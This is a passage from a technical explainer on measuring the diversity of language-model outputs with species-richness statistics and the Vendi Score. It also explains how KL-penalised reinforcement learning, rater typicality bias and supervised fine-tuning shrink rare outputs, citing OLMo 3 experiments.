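$${}^{2}D^{Z} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i,j} z_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j}$$

The similarity between two landmarks is $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the number of steps between them in Wikidata, an online database of linked concepts. St Stephen's is three steps from Karlskirche, another church, which gives a similarity of 0.25, and four steps from the State Opera, which gives 0.20.

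This adjustment lowers the highest diversity figure in the study from 6 to below 3.5, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the models are considerably less diverse than the Hill numbers suggest. Much of the drop comes from the similarity scale itself. No pair of landmarks has a similarity below 0.20, so six equally common landmarks that were as different as the scale allows would have a diversity of 3.0 instead of 6, and a thousand such landmarks would have a diversity of just under 5.

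### Similarity without clusters

The Leinster–Cobbold number still needs categories. The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), needs only a similarity between each pair of outputs. For $n$ outputs, let $K$ be the table of all pairwise similarities, with 1 on the diagonal, and let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. The eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can play the part of species shares in the Hill number of order 1:

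$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2024) proved that the eigenvalues equal the species shares when every similarity is 1 or 0. It also put the eigenvalues into the general Hill formula, which gives a Vendi Score for every order.

Suppose a model writes three biographies. Two describe women who work in hospitals and have a similarity of 0.8. The third describes a nurse on a ship and has a similarity of 0 to both:

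$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8 & 0\\ 0.8 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of $K/3$ are 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07, and the score is 2.35. A clustering rule would have to either merge the hospital biographies, which gives an order-1 Hill number of 1.89, or separate them, which gives 3.

The standard score detects missing rare outputs poorly. Pasarkar and Dieng got a score of about 3 on a very uneven test collection with four classes, and they recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity. But low orders also give more weight to slight differences in wording. At order 0.1, the three biographies score 2.90, almost as much as three unrelated texts.

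Sample size is also a problem. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) reports that the score may not converge at the usual sample sizes, which are below 20,000. In *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026), scores for three large image collections were still rising at 20,000 images, about the most an exact calculation can handle. Comparing samples of different sizes is therefore misleading here too, and the analyst cannot correct for coverage, because coverage is estimated from singletons and there are none without clusters.

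### Grouping claims by meaning

Any similarity score also depends on what the software treats as similar. In *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared the statement that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory with its denial. A standard text-embedding model, which converts texts to vectors, gave this contradictory pair a similarity of 0.94.

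They therefore grouped claims by mutual entailment, which puts two statements together only if each implies the other. "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" implies "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989", but not the reverse, so these count as two species. The rule keeps contradictions apart, but it counts the same fact at different levels of detail as several species.

Wright and colleagues took 200 prompt templates from real conversations with ChatGPT and combined each with 155 topics, such as marriage, K-pop and the Berlin Wall. They gave the prompts to 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families. A language model split the 1.7 million responses into about 70 million single claims. Clustering software then compared each claim with the six most similar earlier ones. If the claim and an earlier one entailed each other, it joined the earlier claim's cluster. Otherwise, it started a new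 cluster.

Coverage ranged from 20% to 80% across models, so Wright and colleagues rarefied the samples for each topic to the lowest coverage among the models. They then calculated the Hill number of order 1, and ran the same analysis on the top Google results for each topic. GPT-5, the most diverse model, scored 2,621, against 3,110 for 40 web pages. They describe GPT-5 as at least 18.6% less diverse than search, but its score is about 16% lower; the 18.6% is the difference as a share of GPT-5's score. The true gap is probably larger, because coverage of the web pages was usually below 20%, which makes the search score a lower bound.

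Several other patterns emerged:

- Scores broadly rose from older to newer versions of Llama, Gemma and GPT, but not of Qwen.
- Supplying paragraphs from the web pages along with the prompt raised the average score from about 940 to 1,600.
- Small models scored about 400 points higher than large ones.
- In five of eight countries, the models' claims about local topics reflected English Wikipedia better than Wikipedia in the local language.

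Wright and colleagues computed these scores without checking whether the claims were true, so a model that invents a different date each time adds a new species each time. Small models could score higher partly because they make more errors. The study also sampled with top-p 0.9, which cuts off part of the tail before measurement begins.

Unmerged paraphrases cause similar inflation. Wright and colleagues checked singletons using an automated judge, which they had compared with human ratings, and it classified about 14% of them as belonging in an existing cluster. Grouping by similarity alone reduced this figure to 0.4%, but it also put more claims with different meanings in the same cluster, and average cluster coherence fell from 4.17 to 3.48 on a five-point scale.

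An error rate of 14% among singletons affects estimates of the number of unseen species more than estimates of the missing mass. Suppose a sample of 1,000 claims has 200 singletons and 50 doubletons, and 28 of the singletons belong in large clusters. Merging those 28 into their clusters lowers the missing mass from 20% to 17%, but it lowers Chao1's estimate of unseen species from 400 to 296, because the formula squares the number of singletons. In a sample as small as the 15 oil answers, a single unmerged paraphrase can distort the estimate.

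If the error rates were the same for two models, the errors would do limited harm to a comparison between them, but a model that rephrases more will usually have more paraphrases left unmerged. Order 1, which Wright and colleagues chose, makes the measure less sensitive to these errors and also to the loss of rare claims.

### KnowSum: names with a catalogue behind them

Both rules are easier to apply when a catalogue of correct answers exists. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used catalogues to estimate how many mathematical theorems and human diseases a model can name. Their method, KnowSum, has five steps:

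1. Ask the model the same question many times.
2. Discard answers that do not match an outside source. For theorems, the sources are Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and for diseases the source is the Disease Ontology, which has 11,872 entries.
3. Merge different names for the same item, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "Theorem of Pythagoras".
4. Count how many items appear once, twice, three times and so on.
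5. Use a smoothed version of the Good–Toulmin series to estimate how many new items would appear in a further sample 100 times as large, and add them to the items already seen.

Li and colleagues planned 30,000 requests for lists of 20 theorems and 3,000 requests for lists of 50 diseases. They tested nine models, all since superseded.

| Model | Theorems seen | Theorems, estimated total | Diseases seen | Diseases, estimated total |
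|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

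The estimates change several rankings. GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total. Gemini 1.5 Flash named more diseases than DeepSeek-V3, but its estimated total is less than half of DeepSeek-V3's.

Even with a catalogue, the validity rule let some errors through. Two of Mistral 7B's eight most frequent "theorems" are "List of Theorems" and "Theorem", which passed because they contain the required word and match a page in one of the sources.

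The table also compares models at unequal sample sizes. Dividing the published counts of common theorems by their published shares gives about 17,000 valid items for Mistral 7B, 92,000 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 570,000 for DeepSeek-V3. "100 times as large" therefore means a different number of further draws for each model.

In a separate test, Li and colleagues asked each model 1,000 times to invent a dream job for a language model. Llama 3 3B gave 770 distinct answers, DeepSeek-V3 gave seven and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave three. These differences are clear without extrapolation, but the exact counts depend on a similarity threshold that Li and colleagues set from the pooled answers of all nine models. Adding a tenth model could therefore change the other nine models' species counts.

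### Can a sample support a hundredfold forecast?

KnowSum's estimated totals depend on extrapolating to a further sample 100 times as large as the original, or $t=100$ in the notation of the Good–Toulmin series. The logarithmic limit that Orlitsky and colleagues proved is much lower, since the natural logarithm of 600,000, the number of theorem names requested from each model, is about 13.

Orlitsky and colleagues also give an error bound for the type of smoothing KnowSum uses, $n^{-\log_2(1+1/t)}$, up to a constant factor. At $n=600{,}000$ and $t=100$, it is about 0.83. On the same scale, always guessing that half of all further draws will be new species has an error of at most 0.25. The bound therefore does not guarantee useful estimates at this range. The estimates may still be accurate, because the bound is for the worst possible distribution and real ones may be easier.

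Li and colleagues tested their forecasts by hiding part of each sample and predicting how many new items the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but the tests only went up to $t = 3$.

They chose $t=100$ because the estimates stopped growing at around $t=80$, which might suggest that the method had found nearly everything. However, the formula levels off whatever the model knows. It multiplies the number of items seen $s$ times by the weight

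$$h_s=-(-t)^s\,P\Big(\text{Bin}\big(k,\tfrac{1}{t+1}\big)\ge s\Big)$$

Here $\text{Bin}$ is a binomial random variable and $k$ is the number of terms in the series, which Li and colleagues set to 6, 8 or 10. As $t$ grows, the weight on singletons approaches $k$ and the weight on doubletons approaches $-k(k-1)/2$. When $k=6$, the singleton weight is already 5.7 at $t=80$ and cannot exceed 6.

If every item in a sample is a singleton, the share of the estimated total already seen therefore depends only on $k$ and $t$. At $t=100$ it is 15% for $k=6$, 12% for $k=8$ and 10% for $k=10$. Another KnowSum experiment produced almost the same figures. Models answered 340 biomedical questions, and Li and colleagues counted the subject keywords attached to the questions answered correctly. The seen share was 15% for both models with $k=6$, between 12% and 14% for the six with $k=8$, and 10% for the one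 with $k=10$. These shares mostly reflect the estimator's setting and are weak evidence of what the models know.

Longer forecasts need an assumption about the shape of the tail. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, analyses the common assumption of a power law, under which the number of species keeps growing as a fixed power of the sample size. The forecast is then

$$\hat{U}(t)=S_{\text{obs}}\big((1+t)^{\alpha}-1\big),\qquad \alpha=\frac{f_1}{S_{\text{obs}}}$$

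For a sample with 1,000 species, half of them singletons, this formula predicts about 9,000 new species at $t=100$. Its prediction never levels off as $t$ grows, whereas KnowSum's always does. We cannot tell from the observed counts which formula is right at such a large $t$.

### Lists and long answers are not independent draws

The estimators assume that draws are independent, and a request for a list breaks this assumption. Once a model has written "Pythagorean theorem", it is unlikely to write it again in the same list. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash produced that theorem 30,000 times, about once per list, but it made up only 6.5% of the valid items. If the prompt had asked for one theorem at a time, the same model might have given this answer in most sessions. Lists therefore make a distribution look more even than it is. The prompt also asked for variety and for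 rare theorems, so the results are specific to that request.

The claims in Wright and colleagues' study are not independent, because each response contributes about 41 of them on average. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a study of prompt wording, uses Chao1 to estimate how many useful prompt fragments its search has missed. The paper acknowledges that its samplers generate fragments in batches, so these draws are not fully independent either.

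Eriksson treats the whole set as one draw. Trading cards, for example, come in packs, and the cards in one pack may depend on each other even though the packs are independent. Eriksson proves that the Good–Toulmin forecast keeps the same rate of accuracy for such data, provided that the sets have a maximum size. For a list prompt, the analyst should count how many lists contain each item and calculate the uncertainty from 30,000 lists, not 600,000 names. This corrects the statistics, but the forecast still applies only to further lists, not to how often the model would name a theorem when asked for just one.

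### Why total richness may have no useful value

Even with independent draws and perfect clusters, the total number of species may be a poor quantity to estimate. Without truncation, a language model assigns some probability to almost every string, including nonsense, so the number of possible outputs is enormous and doesn't indicate what users will encounter. Top-p truncation reduces this number but makes it depend on the chosen threshold.

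Orlitsky and colleagues note that methods for estimating total richness assume a known minimum probability for every species. Language models have no natural minimum, so the analyst has to set one, for example by asking how many valid answers have a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. Eriksson distinguishes how much a searcher could discover from how much the searcher will discover in a finite search. For a generative model, the number of new species in the next 1,000 outputs is usually the more useful quantity, though it does not show whether different prompts could produce the remaining species.

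A catalogue also limits the count, so a model scored against the Disease Ontology can be credited with at most 11,872 diseases. Richness within a catalogue is meaningful, but it excludes legitimate answers that the catalogue lacks.

### A protocol for a sound measurement

1. **Fix the source.** Record the prompt, model version and sampling settings. Use a temperature of 1 without top-p to study the model's own distribution, or the product's normal settings to study what users receive.
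2. **Write the rules before sampling.** Define what makes two outputs the same and what makes an output valid. If the comparator is a census, use its categories. For an attribute known in advance, a simple test of proportions is enough.
3. **Draw one output per session.** If the task needs lists or long answers, treat each response as one draw.
4. **Filter, group and check.** Report how many outputs were invalid. Have people inspect a random sample of singletons for errors and unmerged paraphrases, and recalculate the estimates with the corrected counts.
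5. **Compare at equal coverage.** Report the number of valid outputs, the singletons and doubletons, and Hill numbers of orders 0, 1 and 2. Obtain the margins of error by resampling whole responses.
6. **Keep forecasts short.** Predict no further than about double the sample, and test the method first by using half the data to predict the other half. Report Chao1 as a minimum.
7. **Change the grouping rule.** Repeat the analysis with coarser and finer species. If two models change places, the ranking depends on the rule and the report should give both results.

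## Why would fine-tuning push rare outputs below their original share?

Suppose a base model writes 10% of its nurse biographies about men, and its fine-tuned version writes only 2%. This drop could happen even if nobody thought the biographies of men were worse. Reinforcement learning can shrink a rare output's share because of a tiny difference in score, and sometimes without any difference. Supervised fine-tuning can shrink it because of what the example answers leave out.

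### The optimum under a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, every answer $y$ earns a reward $r(y)$. The reward comes from an automatic check of correctness or from a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. If $\pi_0$ is the base distribution, $\pi$ the new one and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, training maximises

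$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

In practice the starting point is often the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the argument then applies to that model's shares.

To find the maximum, move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

Dividing the denominator by its sum over all answers, $Z$, turns it into a probability distribution, $\pi^*$. The objective then equals $\beta\ln Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is

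$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use it to compare any two answers. $Z$ cancels, which leaves

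$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\Big)$$

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the base proportions stay the same at any value of $\beta$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example with five answers. The base model assigns 10%, 22% and 18% to three valid answers and 25% to each of two invalid ones. As the penalty weakens, the valid answers approach 20%, 44% and 36%, which are their original shares rescaled to sum to 100%.

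So at the optimum, a correctness check alone doesn't lower the probability of rare valid answers, but it doesn't raise it much either. If half of a base model's answers are valid, each valid answer's probability can at most double, for example from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a method for exploring such answers, describes this as systematic neglect of rare but valid reasoning paths.

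### Small gaps in reward

When rewards differ, however, fine-tuning multiplies the odds between two options by the exponential of their reward gap divided by $\beta$. Suppose a 10% option scores 0.1 less than a 90% option and $\beta$ is 0.05. The exponent is −2, so the odds of the rarer option fall from about 0.11 to 0.015, and its share falls to 1.5%. GX-Chen and colleagues call 0.001 a commonly used value of $\beta$. At that value, the same gap makes the better-scoring of two initially equally likely answers more than $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other.

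Fine-tuning can shrink a rare group's share even when both groups have the same average reward. In one hypothetical case, every biography of a man scores 0.5, while half the biographies of women score 0.4 and half score 0.6. At $\beta=0.05$, the high-scoring biographies gain much more weight than the low-scoring ones lose, and the men's share falls from 10% to 2.9%.

Minority tastes can disappear in the same way. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis for reward models, the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, the reward gap is $\ln(7/3)$, or 0.85. After fine-tuning, a base model that mentioned the two fruits equally often would mention oranges 30% of the time at $\beta=1$, but only 0.02% of the time at $\beta=0.1$. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models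 with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse and shows that it can occur even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. The base model's own bias also carries through, so if it starts at 90% apples, the optimum at $\beta=1$ is 95.5% apples.

### Non-zero probability and practical disappearance

An appendix to *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability widely, prevents mode collapse. The proof relies on the exponential in the formula for $\pi^*$, which is always positive. So if the base model gives every answer some probability, the optimum does too, a property called full support.

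The proof is correct, but it shows only that the probability is never exactly zero. At $\beta=0.001$, a gap of 0.1 leaves a 10% option with a probability of about $4\times10^{-45}$, so it will never appear in practice. According to the same appendix, the distribution concentrates on the highest-scoring answers as the penalty weakens. Top-p truncation can remove the option much earlier, since even a threshold of 0.95 excludes it once its share has fallen to 1.5%.

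An entropy bonus does more than guarantee full support. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a bonus of strength $\eta$ changes the optimum to

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_0(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)}{\beta+\eta}\Big)$$

The exponent on the base distribution is now below 1, which flattens the distribution. With equal rewards and $\eta=\beta$, a 10% share rises to 25%. But the bonus raises the probability of unlikely nonsense as well as good answers, and it weakens the effect of the reward that would suppress the nonsense.

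### Raters' taste for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper named after the prompting remedy it proposes, argue that human ratings contain a systematic gap in favour of common answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference typicality bias, and use the base model's log-probability as a measure of how typical a text is:

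$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_0(y)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. In the formula for the optimum, the extra term becomes $\exp\big((\alpha/\beta)\ln\pi_0(y)\big)$, which is $\pi_0(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$. Multiplying it by the $\pi_0(y)$ already there gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

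Any positive bias makes $\gamma$ greater than 1 and sharpens the distribution, even among answers of identical quality. If two equally good answers have base shares of 10% and 90%, the smaller share falls to $0.1^{1.5}/(0.1^{1.5}+0.9^{1.5})$, or about 3.6%, at $\gamma=1.5$, and to $0.01/0.82$, or 1.2%, at $\gamma=2$. An even split stays even at any $\gamma$ because neither answer is more typical.

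A $\gamma$ of 2 works like a temperature of 0.5, but on whole answers instead of tokens, and this difference matters for any audit of attributes. Thousands of different biographies describe a male nurse. The formula raises the probability of each text to the power $\gamma$, and the new share of men is the sum over all texts about men. If $s_m$ and $s_w$ are the base shares of men and women, the new odds, for texts of equal quality, are

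$$\Big(\frac{s_m}{s_w}\Big)^{\gamma}\Big(\frac{D_w}{D_m}\Big)^{\gamma-1}$$

where $D_m$ and $D_w$ are the Hill numbers of order $\gamma$ within each group. When the texts in a group are equally common, the Hill number is just the number of texts. The next table applies the formula to a base share of 10% for men, with invented numbers of texts.

| Equally common texts about men | Equally common texts about women | Men's share at γ = 2 |
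|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 1 | 90 | 53% |
| 100 | 9 | 0.1% |

The figures of 3.6% and 1.2% therefore hold for an attribute only if both groups are equally varied. In the second row, every text has a probability of 1%, so the shares don't change. In the third row, the model always writes the same story about a man, and that story is more typical than any single story about a woman. Typicality bias raises a minority's share if the model describes that minority with one stock text, and lowers it if the model describes the minority in many ways.

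### The test on HelpSteer

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. In these pairs, the answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5 (standard error 0.07 for both). Moving from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.46 and 0.49.

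The result is strong evidence that the raters favoured typical answers among those they considered equally correct. It is weaker evidence that the raters were biased, because typical answers may also have been clearer or more complete, which are legitimate reasons to prefer them.

The estimate also cannot be used directly in $\gamma=1+\alpha/\beta$, because the regression used the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If all answers were 200 tokens long, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 in the regression would equal $0.57/200$, or 0.00285, in the derivation. At $\beta=0.05$, that gives a $\gamma$ of 1.06, which would lower a 10% share to 8.9%. At $\beta=0.005$, $\gamma$ would be 1.57 and the share would fall to 3.1%. The same measured bias could therefore be a minor or a major cause of narrowing, depending on answer length and the strength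 of the penalty.

The regression also involved no training, so it cannot show how much of any model's lost variety comes from typicality bias. In four other preference datasets, Zhang and colleagues found that raters preferred the more probable answer 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. Those comparisons do not hold correctness constant, and in one dataset the rater was GPT-4.

### Expected reward without a penalty

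Some developers leave out the KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues point out that if one answer then has the highest reward, the optimal model gives it all the probability. Dymetman notes that if many answers tie for the highest reward, a model that always repeats one correct answer scores the same as one that keeps the base model's full variety of correct answers. How much variety remains then depends on the course of training.

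Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse that course for a model with a separate adjustable score for each outcome. Let $p_i$ be the current probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. If training follows the gradient of expected reward, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

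The model can only learn from answers it produces, so each outcome's update is multiplied by that outcome's probability. If two outcomes are equally good, the more common one therefore gains probability faster, and the gap between them widens.

Fine-tuning reduces the rarer of two equally rewarded answers only when the model also produces some worse answers. If every outcome had the same reward, all advantages would be zero and nothing would change, so the claim by Sinha and colleagues that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal needs this qualification. For example, a model might start by giving 45% and 5% to two valid answers with identical rewards, and 50% to an invalid one. Solving the equations numerically shows that the rarer answer's share of the valid probability falls from 10% to about 3.9% when the invalid answer is down to 10%, and to about 1.2% when the invalid answer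 is down to 1%.

Their proof also covers only the objective without a penalty. A KL penalty pulls the ratio back towards its base value, though a weak one may not do so in time. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of penalties, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one number. Most settled on 1, which the base model already produced more often, even though the optimum would have kept the base proportions. Equal rewards therefore don't protect the rarer output in practice if training amplifies an early lead.

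Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the current probability of its outcome. This cancels the multiplier, and the shares settle in proportion to the rewards. Their algorithm estimates the probabilities from a group of answers to the same prompt, and sets a minimum for these estimates so that a very rare outcome does not cause a huge update. They tested it with Gemma-3 4B on puzzles with a known, finite set of valid solutions. Using it instead of GRPO, a standard algorithm that scores each answer against its group, raised the share of valid solutions found from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures and from 9.5% to 61% for Boolean expressions. They do not report what the model found before training, so readers cannot tell from these figures how much GRPO had removed.

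GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of good but improbable answers. In the example of 10% and 90% shares, adding $\beta\ln 9$ (0.11 at $\beta=0.05$) to the rarer answer's reward makes the two equally likely. With this change, many runs of the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often. When rewards are equal, both methods target equal coverage.

### Reverse and forward KL

Another common explanation concerns the direction of the KL divergence. For a target $q$ and a model $\pi$, the two directions are

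$$\text{forward: }\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)},\qquad \text{reverse: }\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}$$

Reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty minimises the reverse KL divergence, with $\pi^*$ as the target. *TMPO* (2026) explains that an answer the model never produces, so that $\pi(y)=0$, adds nothing to the reverse divergence, however common it is in the target, but makes the forward divergence infinite.

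The rarer a group is, the less reverse KL penalizes a model for dropping it. If a model drops a group with share $s$ and rescales the rest, the reverse KL is $-\ln(1-s)$, which is 0.105 for a 10% group and only 0.005 for a 0.5% group. *TMPO* concludes that a model can collapse under reverse KL "without penalty", which is slightly too strong, because the dropped probability moves to the remaining groups and increases their terms.

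GX-Chen and colleagues object that the direction of the divergence matters less than people think. If a model is flexible enough to match the target exactly, both divergences reach zero at the same distribution, and any narrowness comes from the target. Real models cannot match every target, and Dymetman argues that weak penalties become dangerous when they can't. In his example of five answers, one candidate model is 93% valid and close to the ideal proportions, while another is 98% valid but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. A calculation from his numbers shows that the second candidate scores higher whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.064, because its small gain in validity then outweighs its large loss of variety.

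Switching the penalty to forward KL changes the optimum to $\beta\pi_0(y)/(\Lambda-r(y))$, where $\Lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table compares the two penalties for an option with a base share of 10% and a reward 0.1 below the alternative's.

| β | Share with a reverse-KL penalty | Share with a forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.9% | 5.1% |
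| 0.05 | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.0005% | 0.9% |
| 0.001 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴³% | 0.1% |

The forward penalty is much gentler when $\beta$ is small, but the option still loses 99% of its share in the last row. When rewards are equal, both penalties leave the base proportions unchanged.

### What supervised examples leave out

Supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL, with the example answers as the target. This ought to protect rare answers, and it does protect those that appear among the examples. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that if a set of answers has a share $a$ in the examples and $b$ in the model, the divergence is at least

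$$a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

For any positive $a$, this expression grows without limit as $b$ approaches zero, so the loss penalizes the model for dropping rare answers that appear in the examples. If the set is absent from the examples, $a$ is zero and the expression becomes $-\ln(1-b)$, which is smallest when $b$ is also zero, so the same loss pushes the model to stop producing those answers.

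So if developers take their examples from a few writers, or from one other model, the best fit reproduces those teachers' habits. If 2% of the teachers' nurse biographies are about men, the optimum of the loss function is 2%, even if the base model started at 10%, though short training runs may stop well before reaching that optimum. A small set of examples can also easily miss a rare group, even when the teachers are perfectly representative.

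*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) attributes the narrowing of outputs to two processes. The model overfits to the dominant patterns in a small dataset and neglects the rare ones, and it forgets some of the variety it learned in pretraining.

Random error in a small dataset has a similar effect. If a model copied the frequencies in $n$ examples, the expected probability that two of its outputs match would be $C+(1-C)/n$, where $C$ is the matching probability in the source. The copy is therefore less diverse than the source on average. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) examined this with 10,000 small models for each of several artificial languages. Models that started from a spread-out distribution were too diverse after very few examples, but most of the others were not diverse enough. When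 the starting distribution already favoured the language's most common outputs, as a pretrained model's might, collapse occurred even with the smallest samples.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reverses the usual contrast between supervised training and reinforcement learning. It argues that supervised training has to take probability from old behaviour to cover the new examples, whereas reinforcement learning can shift one region of the distribution without changing the rest. This argument is about keeping older knowledge and skills, so reinforcement learning could still reduce the variety of answers to a single prompt.

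Self-distillation combines features of both methods. A copy of the model, the teacher, sees a correct answer as a demonstration and scores the model's own attempts token by token. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) shows that, even at its optimum, self-distillation need not preserve the base model's proportions among equally correct answers. Common answers are more likely to serve as the demonstration, and the teacher gives higher scores to attempts that resemble it. In a simulation with 100 possible actions and two equally rewarded regions, self-distillation collapsed onto the region that the base distribution slightly favoured at every penalty strength tested. GRPO covered both regions whenever the penalty was above zero.

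## How much variety does fine-tuning remove?

The theory explains why fine-tuning might narrow a model's outputs, but only experiments can show by how much. The best evidence comes from comparing a base model with its own fine-tuned versions on the same tasks. They share an architecture and pretraining corpus, so a difference between their outputs probably comes from the later training.

### Three training lineages of OLMo 3

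Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3. One is the base model, and the others belong to three lineages that descend from it:

- Think reasons step by step before it answers. Its supervised examples are about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning follow.
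- Instruct answers directly. It goes through the same three stages, but its 2.2 million supervised examples come from a wider range of sources.
- RL-Zero skips the first two stages and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It has six variants, which differ in the rewards and the length of training.

The 15 tasks include summaries, maths, programming, stories and questions about contested topics. Each model produced 16 outputs per prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning text from Think's outputs and compared only the final answers.

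Their main measure is semantic diversity. Software converts each output into a vector $e_i$, and the score is one minus the average similarity between the vectors. With $K=16$ outputs,

$$D = 1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

A score of 0 means the software detects no difference in meaning between the outputs. The table gives the average change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's score.

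| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The average score fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi Score, which has a maximum of 16 here, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Stories started with the most variety and dropped from 6.9 to 2.6. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics, Think lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity.

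Variety in wording often moved in the opposite direction from semantic diversity. In Think's stories, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who counted only distinct phrases would conclude that fine-tuning had made the stories more varied.

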